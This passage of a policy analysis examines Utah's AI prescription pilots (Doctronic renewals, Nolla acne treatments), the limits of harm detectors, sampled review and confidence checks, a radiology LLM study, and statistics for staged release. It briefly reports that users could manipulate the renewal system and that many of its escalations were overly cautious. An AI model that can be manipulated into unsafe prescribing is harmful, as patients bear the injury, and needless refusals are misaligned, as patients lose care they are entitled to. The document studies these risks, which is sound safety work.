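A pilot's list of allowed drugs can also grow. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety, but hopes to add some once it has proved the system safe. In a commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the health law scholar Michelle Mello says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that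 she also warns of "scope creep". Once customers have accepted a system, its developer may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

### Renewing prescriptions in stages

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against records from Surescripts, a prescription network, and sends the case to a clinician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

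The agreement includes several harm detectors. The system has to escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Separate software looks for dangerous drug interactions and other warning signs, and a language model evaluates every conversation. The agreement doesn't list a threshold for the model's own confidence among the triggers or set a minimum share of dangerous cases that the detectors must catch.

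These detectors can act only on the facts they receive. A patient may forget a recent hospital stay or not know that a blood test was abnormal. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials therefore considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

Utah has since approved a second kind of pilot, in which an AI system writes new prescriptions. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering the service in October 2026 to adults with mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review. The table compares the two pilots.

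| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | About 190 | Eight, all applied to the skin |
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients; after a later change, 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
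| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | At least 95% |

Some news reports differ from the state's page on details of Nolla's stages. 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly checks of a sample in the last stage, while the state's page specifies monthly checks. The state's page also lists a requirement that two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, whereas HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) mentions only one.

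Both companies need a legal exception to operate. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waivers don't protect a company from lawsuits, and every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician.

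### Results from the renewal pilot

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

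Per 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals (72% coverage). Physicians would approve about 655 of these and question about 65. The system would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. It would therefore escalate about 12% of the requests that the first reviewer considers suitable for renewal (87 of 742). This calculation assumes that the 31% rate of unnecessary escalation applies to all escalations.

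A second physician then reviewed the cases that the first had questioned. When approval by either physician counted as agreement, the rate rose from 91% to 97%. This second review could only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Doctronic would need the higher figure to meet the 95% standard required of Nolla.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They judged the AI's recommendations rather than deciding each case blind, which may have made agreement more likely. The American College of Physicians objected in a letter that agreement rates alone don't show the system is safe for independent use. Two physicians and an AI can all miss a danger that the patient never mentioned.

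In an earlier study in Doctronic's application, which covered 500 urgent care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. This study has a similar limitation, since company leaders were among its authors and it tested urgent care rather than renewals.

The severity of Doctronic's disagreements with physicians is a better guide to safety than their frequency. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring, but they show little about how safe the system would be without physician review, because a physician had to authorise every renewal and could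 stop a bad one before it reached a patient. An outside test also found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision.

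The results may also change how often the system abstains. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because many escalations were overly cautious, but the state said overcaution was welcome in a new system. The state's rules for the pilots require companies to treat an escalation as the system working correctly, and it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Doctronic may still have a commercial reason to complete more renewals. If it loosens the triggers for escalation, the physicians would need to check whether dangerous renewals rise as unnecessary escalations fall.

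### New prescriptions for acne

Patients in the Nolla pilot answer a medical questionnaire and scan their faces with an app. The system scores how severe their acne is and chooses a treatment from the permitted list. It can't prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. According to HealthDay, Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that the most likely side effects of the permitted creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling. Most errors should therefore be mild and easy to notice.

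The pilot uses both fixed safety rules and uncertainty-based abstention. The rules, which the state calls hard stops, block patients or escalate their cases if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne or have a known reason not to take the drug. According to KDXU, the app also refers a patient to a physician if the AI isn't confident enough to recommend a treatment.

Before physicians reduce their review, the AI must agree with them in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. The state therefore accepts some less serious errors, such as disagreement over which cream to use, but no severe ones, such as missing a pregnancy.

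One hundred patients are enough to test the first condition fairly well. If the AI's true rate of agreement were only 90%, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 patients. The hard stops are more difficult to test because few patients may trigger one. If ten of the 100 patients should be stopped, a system that misses a fifth of such patients would still have an 11% chance of catching all ten. On its page, the state describes meeting both conditions across hundreds of cases, which would make the test stronger. Nolla could strengthen it further by also testing the rules on many invented patients who should be stopped.

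Neither condition tests whether the confidence check works. To test that, the physicians would need to compare the AI's errors above and below its confidence threshold. Nolla must report agreement rates, hard-stop logs and escalation rates to the state, but these don't provide that comparison.

The best available figures come from the company, Nolla. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* cites the company's medical adviser, who said it had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The state has since arranged for a network of outside evaluators to judge whether products meet its standards, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots,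 outside evaluators*. A physician chosen by the medical licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

### What later checks can miss

Reviewing only a sample saves physicians' time but makes rare errors hard to find. Suppose an update causes the AI to write five unsafe prescriptions in a month. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, there is a 59% chance that they miss all five. The AI would have to write 29 unsafe prescriptions for physicians to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a 5% sample, the lowest that Doctronic's agreement allows, it would have to write 59. These figures assume that physicians recognise every unsafe prescription they review.

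A random sample is therefore better at finding common faults than rare, severe ones. Physicians could review a larger share of the prescriptions with the greatest potential for harm, such as blood thinners, even when the AI was confident and no detector flagged them. Doctronic's agreement adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but this would miss a confident, harmful error that no check had flagged.

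Reports from patients and pharmacists can fill some of the gap. Pharmacists can send any AI-generated renewal to a physician, and the system must label these renewals so that pharmacists know which ones to question. In the Nolla pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The pilot thus adds a specific trigger to NIST's general advice about halting a system.

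That trigger works only if someone connects the injury with the prescription. A patient whose face burns after she applies a new cream will probably suspect the cream. But a stroke or bleed in an older patient on a blood thinner has many possible causes, and the family may never think of an automated renewal two months earlier. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report adverse outcomes from its renewals, but only those it becomes aware of.

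## Criteria for keeping a system to lower-risk uses

The AI service in Utah's prescription renewal pilot may renew blood thinners but not methotrexate. People had to set this limit, because neither a confidence score nor a detector's output can show which tasks a system should take on. How much high-stakes work such limits should rule out depends partly on the system's errors and partly on what happens to the people it turns away.

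### Evidence before use

The first reason to restrict a system to lower-risk uses is that harmful errors can pass both the confidence check and the harm detector. In the radiology test of 34 models, about two thirds of the dangerous errors would have passed a confidence cutoff. The main tests of harm detectors used malicious requests, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors catch wrong answers to sincere questions. The case for restriction is stronger when the harm is permanent, because a hospital that learns from the error still can't reverse the patient's injury.

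In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) applies this argument to the renewal pilot. He wants developers to measure risks before deployment, including invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, and doesn't accept exam results as a substitute. He objects to companies setting their own benchmarks, persuading a regulator to accept them, and releasing a system with a promise to study it later. The American Medical Association also insists on a doctor's involvement. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

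Others reply that some failures appear only in use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a pre-release study measures one version of a model on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the FDA is also considering the idea, and asked in an August 2026 discussion paper whether strong monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not guidance and that formal policy may be years away.

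Developers can learn a lot without putting patients at risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the methods in the FDA's paper, including tests on past cases and shadow deployment, in which a system answers real requests but nobody acts on the answers. Developers can use shadow deployment to check whether the answers are right, but they need real use to learn what patients do with an answer or a refusal. That need supports a small, supervised release rather than an open one.

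### People who would otherwise go without help

In *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard of care governments owe their citizens rises as technology improves, as it did with vaccines. They conclude that governments have a duty not to restrict medical AI unnecessarily. Rural patients are one of their main examples, because remote regions are unlikely ever to have the same resources as cities. They accept that better access can sometimes justify lower accuracy.

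Alon Bergman makes a related argument in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. AI that helps doctors see more patients is still limited by the number of doctors, so he thinks only systems that handle some care on their own could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. Doing nothing can also be the most dangerous choice, as it was in the benchmark of specialist referrals.

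However, people without a doctor are also the least likely to have someone who can correct a bad answer. *Solidarity or Segregation?* warns that a persuasive, empathetic chatbot could falsely reassure them that it can adequately replace professional advice. The article presents this risk as plausible but not yet fully established.

Prince and colleagues limit their claim to cases where evidence indicates that AI improves health compared with existing care, and they note that poor care can be worse than none. Their position is fairly close to Bressman's, and they differ mainly on what to do when that evidence is missing. Bressman would not allow the use until someone supplies it. At the other extreme, Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* promotes a model bill that would require a two-thirds majority of the responsible board for any rule restricting an AI's scope of practice. A narrow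 majority that had seen evidence of harm could then be unable to restrict the AI.

Restricting a system may also drive people to tools with fewer safeguards. By OpenAI's count, over 200 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* describes a test in which five popular chatbots refused only two questions, and researchers judged about half the answers problematic and almost 20% highly problematic.

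There is little evidence on how often a refusal leads someone to use a worse tool. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that medicine knows "next to nothing" about patients who use general chatbots for their health. One user in the interviews about emotional support switched chatbots after a refusal, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. A hospital could estimate it by asking a sample of patients what they did after its system turned them away.

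### Whether a doctor's review helps

Many proposals for restriction would let an AI system work under a professional's supervision. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors reject that compromise in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who corrects the AI will probably make its advice worse.

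*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses that one of its co-authors, the investor Vinod Khosla, has invested in a primary care start-up that his son co-founded, although doctors supervise the AI there.

The experiment with 101 generalist doctors gives their argument some support, since doctors with AI scored below leading models alone. But in the test of 15 fixed rules, an emergency physician found potentially harmful answers among those the rules had let through. A reviewer could lower the average quality of advice and still prevent the worst errors. A hospital therefore needs to compare the number of severe errors, as well as average scores, with and without review.

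*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, in which hospitals measure processes associated with good outcomes. Scores for diagnosis or prescribing also measure a process, and they may rise without patients recovering any faster.

Emanuel and Bressman both favour licensing clinical AI, although their headlines suggest less agreement. Under the proposal Emanuel co-wrote with Bergman, an AI system would first have to score at or above the median for recent human candidates on medical licensing exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic before receiving a licence for a defined set of tasks. The licence would expire after a year or two. The main difficulty is deciding which tasks it should cover.

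### Patients' questions about radiology reports

One question about a medical document can be a lower-risk use while another about the same document is not. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested this with 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. They identified ten kinds of question in patients' Reddit posts, then had GPT-4o write one question of each kind about every report. Three older models answered each of the 2,000 questions twice, once with the report alone and once with added details such as the patient's age and insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of them.

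The table shows the share of answers graded accurate and complete for five of the ten kinds of question.

| Kind of question | All three models | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Which part of the body is involved | 96.7% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| What the report says overall | 85.7% | 73.2% | 88.5% | 95.2% |
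| Details of a finding | 83.1% | 68.5% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| How certain the diagnosis is | 82.3% | 62.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

All three models explained terms well but were worse at interpretation. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, did about 35 percentage points worse on the certainty of a diagnosis than on terminology, while the gap for the other two was about 6 points. An operator that limits a system to explanation should therefore allow more interpretation as models improve, and needs new tests to decide how much.

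Accuracy also isn't the same as safety. In the main results table, 131 answers received the worst grade, given for inaccurate answers or clinically significant errors, and 108 of them came from GPT-4o mini. The two stronger models made three such errors in 800 answers about terminology and one in 800 about diagnostic certainty. These counts are too small to rank the two tasks, but they give no sign that explaining terms was safer for those models.

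The models' stated confidence was a poor warning of their worst errors. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and 88% of the worst errors came with a score of at least 8. The published rates imply that each model gave such a score to about 95% or more of all its answers, so a cutoff at 8 would let nearly every answer through. Claude may be a partial exception, since ten of its 26 worst errors scored below 8, compared with roughly 3% of its answers overall. But this result is uncertain because the main table lists only 16 worst errors for Claude.

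Shin and colleagues recommend that a second model audit each answer, and the results from their own grader, Gemini, suggest how well that might work. Among the 1,200 answers that radiologists checked, five had the most severe kind of error. Gemini gave three of these answers the worst grade and the other two full marks. They call this miss rate negligible because they divide the two misses by all 1,200 answers, but Gemini missed two of the five errors that a harm detector would need to catch. It also gave the worst grade to 14 other answers that didn't deserve it. With only five severe errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

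In one summary for a patient, GPT-4o mini wrote that there were "no serious fractures". The original report listed four broken ribs, and the patient also had a dislocated hip. Two of the three radiologists initially gave the summary full marks, then lowered their scores after reading Gemini's explanation. This supports using a second model to help reviewers, even if it is too unreliable to replace them. It also shows that a professional's approval is weak evidence of accuracy unless the reviewer compares the summary with the original report.

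Shin and colleagues conclude that current models are not safe for "standalone, patient-facing interpretive reasoning". They think the models are better suited to explaining facts, and want an independent verifier or a radiologist to check interpretations before patients see them. The models they studied are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but that would not show that newer models give better warning of the errors that remain.

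### Green, yellow and red questions

Harvard Health's *AI in health care* describes a simpler scheme from Adam Rodman, a doctor and AI researcher at the hospital where those radiology reports originated, which sorts patients' questions into green, yellow and red. Green questions are safe to ask without consulting a professional, such as "What is hypertension?", requests for a menu without lactose and help with preparing for an appointment. Questions about new symptoms are yellow, because a chatbot can be a helpful first step before talking to a professional. Questions about treatment, such as "Should I take this medication?", are red, and Rodman tells his patients not to ask them.

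The colours roughly follow what the patient will do with the answer. Someone who asks whether to take a drug will probably act on the answer straight away, while someone who asks what hypertension is usually won't. The methotrexate question is red by this standard.

Rodman puts explaining doctors' notes, lab reports and imaging findings in his green category. The radiology researchers, Shin and colleagues, are stricter. They would let a chatbot explain what a nodule is, but would want someone to check its answer before it told a patient how worrying her nodule was. The summary that left out four broken ribs supports the stricter view, at least for a model as weak as GPT-4o mini.

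Three colours are easy for a patient to remember, but a developer can't assume that a conversation will stay within one of them. A patient might ask what a nodule is and then ask whether she can skip the follow-up scan. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper proposes judging whole conversations because a chat that begins with information can drift into advice.

### Six criteria

In its discussion paper, the FDA proposes rating software on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting alone, and the other measures the consequences of a wrong output. In examples from the paper cited by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the second scale and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, though both only give information. Ending advice with "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive in the FDA's view.

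These scales don't fully cover some of the questions raised in arguments over restriction. Operators should first consider how severe the worst likely error would be and how easily it could be reversed. If it would be mild and easy to undo, they can open the service and correct problems as they appear.

If an error could be severe or permanent, at least one safeguard outside the model has to work. That safeguard could be a user who can check the answer before acting on it, a qualified person with enough time to review the system's output, or a detector with a measured catch rate for that kind of harm in the field where the system is used. Professionals can check answers more easily than patients can, which is why the FDA's paper suggests tighter controls on software for patients, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled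 Medical Devices* (2026).

If none of these safeguards works, the system should do only the part of the task that can't cause the harm. The last criterion, what would happen without the service, helps decide how much the system should still offer. The table applies all six criteria to seven uses.

| Use | Worst likely error, and whether anyone can undo it | Can someone check first? | Qualified person behind it? | Detector tested on this harm? | Without the service | Suggested limit |
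|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a term in a radiology report | Confusion; yes | Yes, in a medical dictionary | The patient's doctor | Barely | The patient looks it up | Open |
| Telling a patient how serious a finding is | Late treatment; often no | Rarely | Only if a clinician reviews it | Barely: three of five errors caught | The patient waits for an appointment | Clinician reviews each answer |
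| Telling a patient how often to take methotrexate | Death; no | Yes, with a pharmacist | Not in an open chat | No | The patient calls a pharmacist | Show the official leaflet and hand over |
| Finding precedents for a lawyer | A misleading court filing; usually, if caught early | Yes, by reading the case | The lawyer | Partly: a second model halved wrong citations | The lawyer searches by hand | Open to lawyers |
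| Telling a tenant the deadline to contest an eviction | Loss of a home; rarely | Yes, with the court | No | No | The tenant may get no advice | Show the court's own text and contact details |
| Moving a customer's retirement savings | A large loss; rarely in full | Yes, if the system has to wait | Only if an adviser approves it | No, tests covered misuse | The savings stay where they are | Adviser approves each transfer |
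| Supporting someone who may be suicidal | Death; no | No | Only if the service has staff | On overdose requests, not on bad replies | The person may be alone | Hand over at once and stay in the conversation |

The retirement and suicide cases both involve severe harm, but delay affects them differently. A saver rarely loses much by waiting, so the system can stop until an adviser approves the transfer. A blank reply could itself harm a suicidal person, so the system should keep talking while it connects the person with someone trained to help. Not all mental health support needs such limits. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* describes as low-risk an app that offers anxious patients a daily coping exercise.

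The tenant is the hardest case, because she could lose her home over a wrong date and may have nobody else to ask. Showing her the court's own words removes the risk that the model invents a deadline, though the system could still choose the wrong page. A legal aid office could let the system calculate the date if it tested the system on real notices and found no harmful errors, but it would first have to decide how many tests were enough.

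### How many clean cases are enough

"Until better methods exist" is too vague to be a condition for opening a use, but an operator can replace it with a maximum rate of harmful failures. A harmful failure here is an answer that passes both checks and would injure someone who acted on it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

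(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had seen no complications from keyhole operations use the rule when they had more than 30 cases.

| Cases with no harmful failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would do as well |
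|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

The target can come from the per-request rule in decision theory. If a harmful answer is S times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when the chance of that harm is below 1/S, so the operator needs about 3 × S clean cases. That is about 300 cases for a harm 100 times as bad as an abstention, and 30,000 for one 10,000 times as bad.

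The rule assumes that reviewers notice every harmful failure. If they recognise only 60%, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, so 500 clean cases show only that the rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends running the same test on a model known to have the fault, as a positive control. A hospital could similarly add drafts with known errors, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis, to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

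The cases must also be independent. To adjust for related cases, Kaur uses an approximation that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In the radiology study, each model gave 4,000 answers about only 200 reports, or 20 per report. With a correlation of 0.1, those answers would count as about 1,400 independent cases, so even a perfect record would give an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.075%.

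Finally, the test cases must resemble real requests. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' questions. A hospital can't infer a maximum failure rate from a clean result on such a benchmark unless it can show that its own requests resemble the benchmark's prompts.

### What the numbers mean for staged release

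In the first stage, a professional should review every answer before anyone acts on it. The operator should count all harmful drafts, including those the reviewer corrects, because the next stage may have no reviewer to correct them. At best, the first 500 patients in Utah's acne pilot could show that the rate of harmful drafts is below 0.6%.

The same arithmetic can guide the size of the next stage. After n reviewed cases with no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/n, so another n unreviewed cases could produce up to about three harmful answers on average. That may be acceptable if the harm is dry skin, but not if it is a serious bleed. If a service went straight from 500 reviewed cases to 10,000 unreviewed ones, the same bound would allow up to 60 harmful answers on average.

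The operator should fix the number of cases and the permitted number of failures in advance. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. Repeating a test until it produces no failures gives much weaker evidence. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of no failures in a batch of 300 cases, but a 63% chance of at least one such batch in 20 separate batches.

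### Rare harms

Ordinary use is an inefficient test of rare harms. If 1% of a hospital's requests concern high-risk drugs, only about 300 of 30,000 requests can test for harmful errors about those drugs. The hospital can instead collect 300 such requests directly. If the system makes no harmful errors on them, the upper bound on the rate of these errors is 1% of high-risk drug requests, or 0.01% of all requests. This works only if the collected requests are typical and the hospital has correctly estimated the share of requests that concern high-risk drugs. Random samples are still necessary for hazards that nobody thought to test.

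Multiplying the miss rates of two separately tested checks assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each check stops all the dangerous drafts in its own test set of 300. The upper bound on each check's miss rate is then 1%, and multiplying the two bounds suggests that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous drafts would get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result that doesn't need the independence assumption. Any draft that gets past both checks must get past each of them, so the two sets together count as 600 trials with no joint failure. The upper bound on the joint miss rate is then 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 50 times the product. Shared failures could account for the whole difference.

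Testing for very rare harms can require impractically many cases. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 cases without harm can't double the odds that a model has half that rate. The operator then needs another kind of evidence, or a design that makes the harm impossible. If a system can only display the official methotrexate leaflet, the operator doesn't need 30,000 cases to show that it never invents a dose, but does need to test whether it picks the right leaflet.

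### After a model update

If a developer replaces the model behind a service after 30,000 clean cases, the operator has no direct evidence that the new version is equally safe, even if it scores higher on exams. Hall Render notes that the company behind the underlying model can influence when a service refuses, so an update could change the rate of abstention as well as the answers. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper proposes testing the final product as configured for real use, not just the underlying model.

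Frequent model updates therefore limit what a service can show by reviewing cases. A service that reviews 200 cases a week needs almost three years to reach 30,000. If its model changes every six months, it can review about 5,200 cases per version, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 1,700.

An operator can save some of this work by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests. Suppose their answers differ in substance on only 1,000 of 30,000 requests. If reviewers have already approved the old answers, they need to read only those 1,000 new ones. This works only if the developer hasn't tuned the new version on those requests and patients still ask similar questions. The operator also has to know that the model has changed. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of updates, and has proposed rerunning a standard test every night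 to catch unannounced changes.

Fixed rules are easier to carry over to a new model. A rule that blocks daily methotrexate for patients without a cancer diagnosis stays the same, so the operator mainly has to check that the software can still find the drug, dose and schedule in the new model's wording.
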